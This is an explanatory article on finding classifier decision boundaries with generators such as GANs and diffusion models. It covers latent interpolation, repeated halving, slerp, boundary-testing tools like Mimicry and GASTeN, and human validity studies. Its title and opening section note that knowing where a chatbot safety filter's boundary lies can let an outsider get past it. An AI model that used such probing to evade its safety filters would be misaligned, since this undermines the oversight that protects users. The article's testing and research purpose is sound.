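# Probing classifier decision boundaries with generative models, and the risk to deployed safety filters

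## What a decision boundary is and how a generative model finds it

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, usually based on a score. It might sort chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease", or online comments into "toxic" and "acceptable". Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes, and a borderline input lies on or close to that boundary. A generative model produces new images or text resembling its training data. Researchers use generative models for probing, which means sending chosen inputs to a classifier to learn where its answer changes. The results help them test the classifier, explain its answers, compare it with people or retrain it.

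Many chatbots run behind a safety filter, a classifier that blocks or flags harmful requests or outputs. An operator who knows where the filter's classification changes can correct its mistakes, but an outsider who knows this may be able to get past the filter.

### Scores, thresholds and distance

Most classifiers compute a score, say 0.83, and then compare it with a threshold. They give one answer if the score is above the threshold and another if it is below. Course notes from the University of Illinois write the boundary as f(x) = T, where f is the score and T the threshold, and picture it as a contour on a map of scores. Moving the threshold therefore moves the boundary, even if the model stays the same.

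The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score w·x + b. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) takes the sign of that score as the answer, so the threshold is zero and the boundary is the set where w·x + b = 0. With two input numbers this is a straight line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane, the same flat shape in higher dimensions. The distance from any input to the boundary is

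|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University keep the sign of the score, so that the distance also tells which side the input is on. With invented numbers: if w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (6, 3), the score is 18 + 12 − 10 = 20, the weight vector has length 5, and x lies 4 units from the boundary. The formula works because the weights are the same everywhere. The score climbs at a constant rate of ‖w‖ per unit travelled in the direction of w, so dividing the score by that rate gives the distance.

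In a deep network the rate is not constant. The input passes through many nonlinear layers, and both the steepness of the score and the direction in which it climbs change from one input to the next. The boundary is a curved surface in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, give the general definition. A network with several classes computes one score per class, the boundary between classes i and j is the set where f_i(x) = f_j(x), and the distance from x is the length of the smallest change to x that produces the tie. For nonlinear scores nobody can feasibly compute that minimum exactly. Elsayed and colleagues replace it with an estimate that treats the scores as linear around x:

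|f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

Here ∇f_i(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is accurate only as far from x as the slope stays the same. *The Missing Margin* (2023) cites evidence that the estimate probably understates the true distance considerably for deep networks.

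So the decision boundary of a deep network has to be found by search, which means trying an input, looking at the network's answer, and trying another. How much a search reveals depends mostly on the choice of inputs.

### Why noise and blended pixels make poor probes

A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 16,384 numbers. Choosing those numbers at random almost always produces something like television static. A classifier will still assign the static to a class, because it has no other option, but a hospital can't learn anything about X-rays from the result. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* points out that most points in pixel space look like noise, and that even searching for an input that the classifier scores highly for some class usually ends in noise, unless researchers build in extra assumptions about what images look like.

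A better method, used by several research groups, is to blend two real images. They take one image from each class, mix the pixel values in varying proportions, and find a point on the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. But an even blend of two chest X-rays shows two overlapping ribcages, which no patient's X-ray would show. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), which uses interpolated images of this kind, acknowledges that they need not stay among natural images. Such blends lack validity, the property a generated input has when people still recognise it as a proper member of the domain being tested.

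Pixel values are also a poor guide to how similar two images are. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that moving an object slightly or changing the lighting alters many pixel values without altering anything a viewer cares about. The boundary point nearest in pixel values may therefore be much less informative than one farther away.

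### Generators, latent vectors and encoders

A generator G avoids both problems by working from a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector z, which it turns into an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all such vectors. For chest X-rays, *medXGAN*, by Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, uses a latent vector of 110 numbers to generate an image of 16,384 pixels. Because G was trained on real X-rays, a small change in z tends to produce a slightly different X-ray with the ribs still in place.

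Two families of generator matter most for images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to fool a second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Each network improves in response to the other, and ideally training ends when the second can do no better than guess.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) explains that some versions of this generation process involve no randomness after the start. In those versions, the initial noise completely determines the final image, so it serves as the latent vector.

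To probe a classifier around a real image, a researcher first needs a latent vector that reproduces that image. Researchers usually get it from an encoder, a network that maps images to latent vectors. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, train their encoders after the generator is finished, then briefly adjust the two together. Instead of using an encoder, Dravid and colleagues search by gradient descent for a latent vector whose image matches the original in both its pixels and the classifier's score. Repeated searches from random starting points found nearly the same vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.965 for brain scans and 0.994 for X-rays, where 1 means the same direction. With a deterministic diffusion model, researchers find the latent vector by running the generation process backwards, which is called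 inversion.

None of these methods reproduces the original exactly. Vlassopoulos and colleagues insist on checking that the classifier assigns the reconstruction the same label as the original. If it doesn't, the search starts on the wrong side of the boundary. They found that training the encoder to preserve the classifier's output could significantly improve this agreement.

### Finding the crossing by repeated halving

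Suppose z₀ is a latent vector whose image the classifier places in class A, and z₁ one whose image it places in class B. The points on the straight line between them are

z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

with t running from 0 to 1. Generating an image at each step is latent interpolation. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) does it with photographs of two galaxies, one compact and one elongated, and gets a row of intermediate galaxies that stretch gradually. For probing, each image then goes to the classifier, so that every value of t has a score, f(G(z(t))).

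If the score changes continuously from below the threshold at one end to above it at the other, it must equal the threshold somewhere in between. Repeated halving finds that point by testing the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends still get different answers, and doing the same again. In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.5, the score at t = 0 is 0.08, and the score at t = 1 is 0.94.

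| Halving | Point tested (t) | Score | Part of the line that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.42 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 0.48 | 0.5938 to 0.625 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.6025 | 0.499 | 0.6025 to 0.6035 | 0.001 |

Ten halvings narrow the search to 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the line, or about 0.001. The classifier has then classified twelve images, including the two ends. The image at t = 0.603 is a borderline input, and the images just to either side of it show what changes as the classifier's answer changes.

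Dravid and Katsaggelos (2022), in *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced a path from an X-ray that their classifier called free of COVID-19 to one that it called positive, and the score for "positive" rose all the way along. In the longer medXGAN work, six images on such a path scored 0, 0.12, 0.44, 0.53, 0.85 and 1, so the path crosses the decision boundary between the third and fourth images. The method's design partly explains this smoothness. The latent vector has one part for anatomy and another for disease, only the disease part changes along the path, and the generator was trained with feedback from the classifier under study. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time, so the path shows what this network associates with COVID-19, which may differ from what the disease looks like.

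With a generator built for some other purpose, the score may rise and fall several times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it rises above the threshold at t = 0.22, falls below it at 0.41 and rises above it again at 0.68. The first halving tests t = 0.5, gets class A, and discards the left half of the line, which contains two of the three crossings. The procedure then converges on 0.68 with no indication that the other crossings exist. A researcher who trusted the result would believe that the classifier assigns everything to the left of 0.68 to class A, when it assigns the images between 0.22 and 0.41 to the other class.

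A path between two inputs can cross a decision boundary even when the classifier gives both endpoints the same label. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* blended the pixels of 25 pairs of images, each pair from the same class. For 6 of the 25, the straight line between the images left the class and came back, so it crossed a boundary at least twice. The sample was small and the blends were in pixel space, but a straight line in latent space could do the same.

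One fix is to scan the line before halving. Testing 21 evenly spaced points on the invented line shows that the classifier's answer changes three times. Six halvings inside each of the three intervals where it changes then locate every crossing to within 0.001. This takes 39 images instead of 12, and the scan can still miss a reversal narrower than the spacing between points.

Halving also finds a crossing on only one line, and a different line may have a crossing closer to the starting image. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore choose several nearby training examples from the opposite class, halve towards each in latent space, and keep the closest crossing. A line they didn't try could still have a closer crossing, but the method's running time hardly depends on the number of dimensions.

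A precisely located crossing may not look borderline to a person. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) describes a generator whose outputs switch abruptly from cheetah to dog along a latent path, with no half-cheetah, half-dog stage. Its developers count this as a strength, since a generator used to make pictures should seldom produce impossible hybrids. It is a problem for probing, because the images on either side of the crossing could be a clear cheetah and a clear dog, and the classifier would be right about both. *LeapFactual* (2025) describes a related problem with generative models whose latent space keeps the classes in separate regions, with gaps that make it difficult to interpolate between them.

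### Straight lines that leave the trained region

The geometry of high-dimensional space creates a further difficulty for the straight line. Developers commonly train with latent vectors whose d numbers are each drawn independently from a Gaussian bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of such a vector averages d. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, show that as d grows, nearly all the vectors lie in a thin shell about √d from the origin. With 512 dimensions, the length is typically about 22.6 (√512) and usually deviates from that by only about 0.7.

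Each number in the midpoint of two such vectors is the average of two independent draws, so it has half the variance of a single draw. The midpoint's squared length is therefore about 512/2 = 256, and its length is about 16, more than nine standard deviations below the mean length of the training vectors. The line between two points on the shell passes through an interior that in practice contained no training vectors, so the generator's output there is unreliable.

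*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives a smaller example, in which the length falls from about 10 to about 7 in 100 dimensions, and shows that the resulting images are weak and washed out. Kilcher and colleagues ran straight lines between opposite points of the shell in a GAN trained on faces. Around the midpoint the images broke down, and the GAN's second network rated them as far less realistic. A borderline input from that stretch would be hard to interpret, since either the change in the face or the breakdown of the image could have changed the classifier's answer.

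White's remedy, now the usual one, is spherical interpolation, or slerp. It follows an arc around the shell instead of a line through it:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₁

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they have equal lengths, every point on the arc has that length too. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and for θ = 90° the formula puts the midpoint at (z₀ + z₁)/√2, whose length is about 22.6 again. Halving works along the arc exactly as it does along the line. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) finds the same contrast for diffusion models: in high dimensions, straight interpolation shifts the distribution of latent vectors, while the spherical kind approximately preserves it. The method remains in use in recent image generators, among them *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026).

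Kilcher and colleagues object that slerp follows a long arc when the angle between the latent vectors is wide, and that this arc may pass through realistic images that have little to do with either end. They prefer to change the distribution of latent vectors so that more of them lie near the origin and straight-line interpolation works, but this requires training a new generator.

Bodin and colleagues show that having the right length does not guarantee that a latent vector will work. When they gave two image models a vector of exactly the most likely length but with all its entries equal, generation failed. Many of the latent vectors recovered by inverting 200 real photographs reproduced the original well but failed a standard statistical test of whether they looked like Gaussian draws. Spherical paths between such vectors often gave poor images. Testing the two endpoints before interpolating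 is a precaution that takes little computation.

Other methods do not follow a fixed curve. Zaher and colleagues compute a path along which the image changes as little as possible, and they measure change with the internal features of a network trained to resist small perturbations. Some test generators instead combine parts of two images' codes, which is called style mixing.

### The part of the boundary a generator can reach

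Even a perfect search along perfect paths has a limit. It can only find latent vectors in the set

{z : f(G(z)) = threshold}

and the images they produce. The classifier's full boundary runs through all of pixel space, while the generator's outputs fill a thin sheet within it. In the X-ray case the sheet has at most 110 dimensions in a space of 16,384. Wherever the boundary does not meet the sheet, probing with this generator says nothing about it.

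Many of the images a generator cannot produce are static, but some are real. Dravid and colleagues show an X-ray and a brain scan that their generators could not reproduce. Both were heavily zoomed in, which was rare in the training data. The reconstructions kept some of the overall structure but lost many details inside it. A hospital might well receive such images, and the classifier might well get them wrong, but no search through the generator's latent space would reveal the error. The amount of training data also matters. The X-ray generator, trained on about 15,000 images, produced much more faithful pictures than the brain-scan generator, trained on about 2,000. If a group of patients is missing from the data, the generator will tend to miss the same group, and a probe that finds no errors is then weak evidence that the classifier handles that group properly.

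White warns that latent spaces often contain dead zones, which are regions that training never filled, even among latent vectors of plausible length. So a person still needs to judge whether a borderline image from a generator is valid.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are another well-known way to change a classifier's answer. They are inputs with a small, carefully chosen perturbation, often too faint to see, so a picture that still looks like a dog can be classified as a deer. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 small photographs, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The boundary was close in all of them. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach it became noticeable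 only beyond about the 50th direction. In a network trained on adversarial examples, the boundary was further away and the changes were noticeable from about the 20th.

A generator-based probe looks for a counterfactual image, which is an altered version of an image that changes the classifier's output through a difference people can see and name, such as a clouded lung or a longer muzzle. Unlike an adversarial example, which shows that the decision boundary passes very close to an image, a counterfactual image shows which visible features move the image across the boundary.

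The distinction between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Zaher and colleagues point out that a search for an input that is close to the original but gets the other answer can produce either one, depending on what counts as close. Using a generator does not remove the ambiguity, because a flexible one can produce adversarial images that still look natural. In their comparison of five latent-space methods on photographs of animals, every method changed the classifier's answer in at least 92% of cases. The method with the highest rate, 98%, did worst on a measure of whether the new image lay among examples of the target class, scoring −0.48. Their own method changed the answer in 95% of cases and scored 0.74. The measure relies on the same general kind of perturbation-resistant features that their method optimises, so the gap may overstate their method's advantage. Still,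 a changed answer alone is evidently poor evidence that a probe has found anything a person would recognise.

### Seeing the score or only the answer

How much probing can reveal also depends on what the classifier returns. A person with score access sees the numerical score, while a person with label-only access sees only the final answer.

Each step of halving uses only which side of the boundary the midpoint is on, so replacing the scores in the table above with the letters A and B would not change the result. Vlassopoulos and colleagues search this way and defend the choice on principle. Developers usually train classifiers to get answers right, not to report accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.8 often does not mean an 80% chance. And someone who has been refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have lowered their estimated risk of default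 from 0.62 to 0.61.

Scores add information to labels, even when they are poor estimates of probability. A score of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 marks an image as a near miss, though its label would be the same as that of an image scoring 0.02. Scores also show whether a path is approaching the boundary. If a scan returns 0.10, 0.47 and 0.12, a pair of crossings may be hidden near the middle point, but the labels would read A, A, A. Some methods need more than labels. For example, Dravid and colleagues trained their X-ray generator using the classifier's gradients, which requires access to the inside of the model.

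## Mimicry and the search for borderline test images

Programmers often test software at the edges of its permitted inputs, where mistakes are most likely to show. For example, a Java method that adds two integers accepts any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 for each, so nobody can try every pair. A boundary tester tries five values for each integer: the lowest, the second lowest, an ordinary value such as 100, the second highest, and the highest. Testing every combination of these values takes 25 tests.

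Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, ask how to test an image classifier at its boundaries. A tester can look up the lowest and highest integer in the Java specification, but no document defines where "5" ends and "6" begins. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a classifier does not reject unsuitable images the way a square-root function can reject a negative number. So a tester has to search for the decision boundary and then check that the images found there are suitable for the test.

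Two earlier tools searched for borderline images. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that get different answers. It converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control the curves, and turns the drawing back into pixels. This works for digits, but nobody has a comparable drawing model for photographs of sharks. *SINVAD* (2020) introduced Sinvad, which changes a latent vector instead of a drawing. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a latent vector and rebuild the image from it. Sinvad adds random noise to latent vectors, recombines the promising ones, and repeats this until the classifier's answer changes.

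Both tools accept any change in the classifier's answer. Weißl and colleagues consider this wasteful because the classifier's scores already suggest where to search. If an image of a 5 gets its second-highest score for "6", the boundary with "6" is probably a good place to look. Their tool, Mimicry, uses these scores to choose a search direction.

### How Mimicry mixes two images

Mimicry needs access to the classifier's scores, but not to its internals. It also needs a StyleGAN, a type of GAN, trained on the same kind of images. One network in the StyleGAN turns a random latent vector z into an intermediate latent vector w, and a second network generates the image from w. The vector w has a separate part for each layer of the second network, and the layers work at different scales. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture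 and finer structure, and the last ones control little besides colour. Mixing a blue car with a white truck in the last layers should therefore mainly change the paint colour, while mixing them in the first layers changes the outline.

Suppose the tester wants to explore the boundary around "5". Mimicry samples a latent vector w₀ for that class and generates the image. If the classifier already gives another answer, Mimicry discards the image and samples again. Otherwise it looks at the scores, which might be 0.93 for "5" and 0.04 for "6", with the rest spread over the other digits. It then samples a second latent vector, w_g, for the class "6", and combines the two:

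w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g

Here κ is a list of weights, one per layer. A weight of 1 keeps that layer of the original image, a weight of 0 replaces it with the target's, and values in between blend the two. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary straight-line interpolation in latent space. Because the weights can differ, an image can take on part of a 6's outline while keeping the stroke and shading of the original 5.

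This freedom means that there is no longer a single line to halve. Mimicry instead uses an evolutionary optimiser, which starts with a population of random lists κ, generates an image from each, and submits the images to the classifier. It keeps and recombines the lists that do best, then repeats the process. The main measure of success is how evenly the classifier's scores are balanced:

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

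where p₁ is the score for the original class and p₂ the score for its rival. At the start of the example this is 0.89/0.97, or about 0.92. If the search reaches scores of 0.50 and 0.46, it falls to about 0.04, and an exact tie gives zero. A second measure rewards lists of weights that differ from those already found, which keeps the population from crowding around one solution. The rival can also change along the way. If "8" overtakes "6" during the search, Mimicry starts balancing "5" against "8", since that boundary is apparently closer.

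### Five datasets, from digits to sharks

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus on classifiers with the same architecture. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ten classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet (seven kinds of fish and three kinds of bird). DeepJanus could run only on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN.

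Each tool could use up to 15,000 classifications for every borderline image. Repeated halving along a line needs about a dozen, so the extra control over the image can take far more classifications. The full 15,000 took Mimicry about 80 seconds on the small images and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, while Sinvad needed less than eight seconds on any dataset.

The researchers measured closeness to the boundary by how far each image's scores were from a perfect tie, meaning 0.5 for each of two classes and zero for the rest. Mimicry's images were significantly closer than DeepJanus's on all three shared datasets. They were also significantly closer than Sinvad's on every dataset except MNIST, where the difference could be due to chance.

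A tie is useful only if it involves the class under test, so the evaluation also counted escapes, which are images whose original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. About 20 online raters per dataset also looked at ten images from each tool and ticked every class they could recognise. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Tool | Escaped | Valid (some class recognised) | Original class recognised | Target class recognised |
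|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 97 | 46 | 42 |
| | Sinvad | 1 | 79 | 36 | 27 |
| | DeepJanus | 2 | 83 | 69 | 9 |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| | Sinvad | 5 | 76 | 27 | 21 |
| | DeepJanus | 13 | 82 | 27 | 21 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 1 | 87 | 24 | 33 |
| | Sinvad | 23 | 67 | 13 | 23 |
| | DeepJanus | 28 | 79 | 33 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0 | 80 | 47 | 9 |
| | Sinvad | 30 | 59 | 26 | 12 |
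| ImageNet (ten classes) | Mimicry | 7 | 71 | 19 | 6 |
| | Sinvad | 59 | 71 | 24 | 6 |

Mimicry's images stay on the intended boundary far more reliably than Sinvad's as the images become more complex. On ImageNet, more than half of Sinvad's images drifted to a boundary between other classes.

The human ratings are harder to interpret. On MNIST, people recognised the original digit in 46% of ratings and the target digit in 42%. They were split between the same two digits as the classifier, which suggests it was right to score them similarly. On CIFAR-10, the classifier also scored the two classes almost equally, but people recognised the original about five times as often as the target, so those images are better evidence of a fault in the classifier.

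On ImageNet, raters saw one of the ten classes in 71% of cases but saw either of the two classes in the mixture in only 25%. In nearly half the ratings, people saw an animal that was not in the mixture. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing features of two animals can produce creatures that nobody recognises. Sinvad did slightly better at preserving the original class because it mostly blurs the picture. A blurred hen still looks like a hen at this resolution, but blurring does not produce a new kind of test.

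In the ratings for both digit datasets, DeepJanus's images kept the original label more often than Mimicry's, an advantage that the boundary distances don't show. A tester who wants clear errors on digits might therefore prefer DeepJanus. All of these percentages are rough, though, because they come from only ten images per tool and dataset.

Newer tools gain speed or realism but need more access to the classifier than Mimicry does. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) replaced the StyleGAN with a diffusion model and adjusted it separately for each test image. They report finding 20–100% more relevant failures than earlier tools, including Mimicry, in a comparable running time, and human raters judged the images up to 90% more realistic. The method uses gradients from the classifier, so the tester needs access to its internals.

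Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, changed one visual attribute at a time instead of mixing two whole images. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits, their tool took about 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 97 for Mimicry, changed the picture less, and came closer to the boundary. Mimicry came closer for a car detector, and there was no clear difference for dog breeds. The tool also relies on gradients for its speed. Without them, just finding the attributes worth changing took about 140 seconds.

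### Training the generator to be ambiguous

Mimicry leaves its generator unchanged and searches for one image at a time. A different approach is to retrain the generator so that most of what it produces is borderline. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, revised a method of this kind called GASTeN, which works on classifiers with two classes. It first trains a GAN in the usual way, until the images look right. Then it brings the classifier into the training and changes the quantity that the generator tries to minimise:

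L = L_GAN + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|

L_GAN is the usual penalty for images that the GAN's second network identifies as fake. C(G(z)) is the classifier's score for the generated image, so the new term is that score's distance from the threshold of 0.5. α sets the weight of this distance.

The two terms conflict because the most realistic images of a 5 or a 3 are mostly clear ones, which the classifier scores near 0 or 1. Teixeira and colleagues measured the trade-off with two numbers, both better when lower. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing statistical features of the generated images with those of real ones. The average confusion distance is the mean distance of the scores from 0.5, so it would be zero if every image lay exactly on the boundary.

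They tested the original method and two revisions. One revision restored some convolutional layers to the two networks of the GAN. The other kept those layers and also replaced the distance in the formula with a squared distance, (C(G(z)) − 0.5)² / 2σ², plus a constant. The choice of σ sets the tolerance. With σ² = 0.005, a score of 0.6 costs 1 and a score of 0.9 costs 16, so the generator has little reason to improve an image that is already near the threshold and a strong reason to move one that is far away. These are the results for the least accurate of three classifiers that separate 5s from 3s, with 10,000 generated images per version:

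| Version | Average confusion distance | FID, all images | Images scoring 0.4–0.6 | FID of those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.221 | 5.8 | 2,620 | 9.2 |
| New layers | 0.083 | 20.5 | 6,756 | 20.1 |
| New layers, squared distance | 0.081 | 26.6 | 6,613 | 26.1 |

Teixeira and colleagues prefer the revised versions, which yield more than twice as many borderline images and never collapsed into producing the same picture repeatedly, as the original did in two runs on another pair of digits. But the last column shows that the original's borderline images were the most realistic, so a tester who can generate many images and discard three quarters of them may do better with the original. For the two more accurate classifiers, the original produced too few borderline images to calculate the figure in that column.

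In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues had the same difficulty with the original GASTeN on a wider range of tasks. They generated 15,000 images for each of 15 combinations of classifier and dataset and kept only those near the threshold. This removed 86% of the images on average and raised the FID by 250 points. FID is unreliable for small samples, so the smaller number of images may explain some of the increase, but a rise that large suggests that many of the remaining images were noise.

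They made the remaining images useful, however, by grouping similar ones and picking a representative from each group. For one classifier that separates 7s from 1s, every representative lacked part of the top of the 7. A developer can check that finding against real handwriting by collecting 7s with a faint or broken top stroke and counting the classifier's errors.

### When the image itself is at fault

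The main objection to testing classifiers with generated borderline images is that the images may be ambiguous to people too. If a classifier gives a smudge 0.5 for "5" and 0.5 for "3", and people can't tell what it is either, the equal scores are sensible and the image does not reveal a fault. This objection applies to Mimicry's MNIST digits with evenly split scores as much as to GASTeN's noise.

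Riccio and Tonella distinguish two ways a test image can fail. First, it may be invalid, meaning that people cannot confidently give it any label from the domain. A crudely edited picture of a dog may look fake but is still valid if it plainly shows a dog. Second, the image may be valid but no longer show what the original showed. Test generators usually assume that the original label still applies, so if the search turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the classifier correctly answers "1", the tool records an error.

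To find out how often this happens, they ran five generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet and collected images that each generator counted as misclassified. Two assessors from an online pool of 220 judged each image, and the researchers dropped images if the two disagreed about validity.

The worst results came from images of house numbers. The assessors agreed on 74 of Sinvad's 100 images and judged 67 of those valid (about 90%). Only 9% of the valid images still showed the original digit, so roughly six of the 74 apparent errors were real. DeepJanus did no better on that dataset, with 61% valid and 9% of those keeping their label. On MNIST, both tools produced only valid images, but 93% of DeepJanus's images kept their label, compared with 58% of Sinvad's.

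DLFuzz, a tool that adds faint noise to the pixels, kept the label in 99% of its valid MNIST images because it hardly changes the picture. Riccio and Tonella regard the resulting adversarial examples as more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where such noise seldom occurs. A generator that makes larger, more natural changes tests something more useful but is more likely to change the correct label. How often the label changes also depends on the starting class, and this study used just one per dataset, the digit 5 or a pizza.

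Checking thousands of images by hand is expensive, so the study also tried two automatic validators. Each contains an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier, and rejects any image the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but some of their mistakes were systematic. DeepJanus draws house numbers in plain black and white, unlike anything in the training photographs. The validators rejected all or nearly all of these drawings, while people accepted 61%. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image from Sinvad, including some people saw as an incoherent patchwork. The autoencoder had learned small details such as textures and edges so well that it could reconstruct almost anything made from them. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, which was the more common problem on house numbers.

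### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

If so many generated images are unusable, one option is to restrict the generator to images it can draw well. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, applied a standard GAN technique called truncation to the kind of StyleGAN that Mimicry uses. It moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

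w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector stays the same, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average, which makes the images more typical of their class and less varied.

The researchers then mixed each truncated vector with one from a rival class, as Mimicry does, but used a single mixing weight, which they found by repeated halving. At each setting, they continued until they had 25 images that changed the classifier's answer. Two raters judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class. A "yes" meets both of Riccio and Tonella's conditions, so it indicates a real error by the classifier. The table shows the number of yeses out of 25.

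| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 16 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| FashionMNIST | 23 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 13 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the yield on MNIST. On FashionMNIST there was little room to improve, and on CIFAR-10 the rise from 13 to 17 could easily be due to chance, given so few images.

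The adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each starting vector, and only as far as needed to get an acceptable image. On MNIST it needed fewer starting vectors, finding 15 real errors from 161, whereas the search without truncation found 11 from 504. On CIFAR-10 it barely helped, finding 13 real errors from 255 starting vectors, compared with 13 from 275 without truncation.

Truncation also made the accepted images less varied, which these counts don't measure. At ψ = 0.6, variety was about a fifth lower on MNIST and a tenth lower on CIFAR-10 than without truncation. A generator already misses some of the unusual images that a classifier will receive in use, and truncation makes it miss more. A tester might therefore find more real errors among typical images but overlook errors on unusual ones.

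### Errors that resemble natural ones

A valid image that the classifier gets wrong may still matter little if nothing like it occurs in practice. Classifiers do make mistakes on ordinary, unaltered photographs, often because they rely on context. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to generate images that cause this kind of error, in which a picture of one thing contains visual elements of another.

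The NatADiff paper compared its images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Ordinary images from the same diffusion model had a distance (FID) of 86.6 from that collection. For NatADiff images made with the classifier ResNet-50 and a randomly chosen wrong class, the distance fell to 53.8. When the wrong class was similar to the right one, it fell only to 73.6, but the images looked better, with fewer visible defects.

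The errors also carried over to classifiers that were not used to make the images. The table shows the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers on ordinary generated images, on images with a conventional pixel-level perturbation, and on NatADiff images whose target class was similar to the true class. The perturbed images and the NatADiff images were both made using ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Ordinary generated images | Pixel perturbation | NatADiff |
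|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Inception | 70.3% | 68.8% | 31.7% |
| Vision transformer | 77.5% | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 71.6% | 71.1% | 34.7% |

The pixel perturbation worked against ResNet-50 but almost no other classifier. NatADiff roughly halved the accuracy of two other classifiers, one of which had been trained to resist adversarial examples. This supports the idea that different classifiers share some misleading cues. However, the accuracy figures assume that each image still shows the class the researchers asked for. If a picture of a tiger has taken on enough features of another class, a person might also hesitate to call it a tiger, which raises the validity problem again.

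### Borderline images as training data

Developers can also add borderline images to a classifier's training data, which should help most where real examples are scarce. A classifier trained on thousands of pictures of one class and a few dozen of another tends to place the boundary too far toward the rare class, so it misses many images of that class.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning*, generate new images to correct this. They take a training image, add noise until much of the detail is gone, and suppress the remaining features of its class. A diffusion model then removes the noise while steering the image towards a class that the classifier easily confuses with the original class. They label the new image as the second class and add it to the training set.

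A wrong label is more harmful in training than in testing, because the classifier will learn it. The method therefore discards images whose internal features are unusually far from those of a typical member of their new class, and images that the classifier confidently assigns to a third class. It also discards images that are unusually close to the typical member, since they provide little information about the boundary. In a test with 100 classes, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, a classifier trained with ordinary generated images reached 48.8% accuracy. Adding filtered borderline images raised this to 50.4%. Without the typicality filter, accuracy fell to about 47%, lower than with no borderline images.

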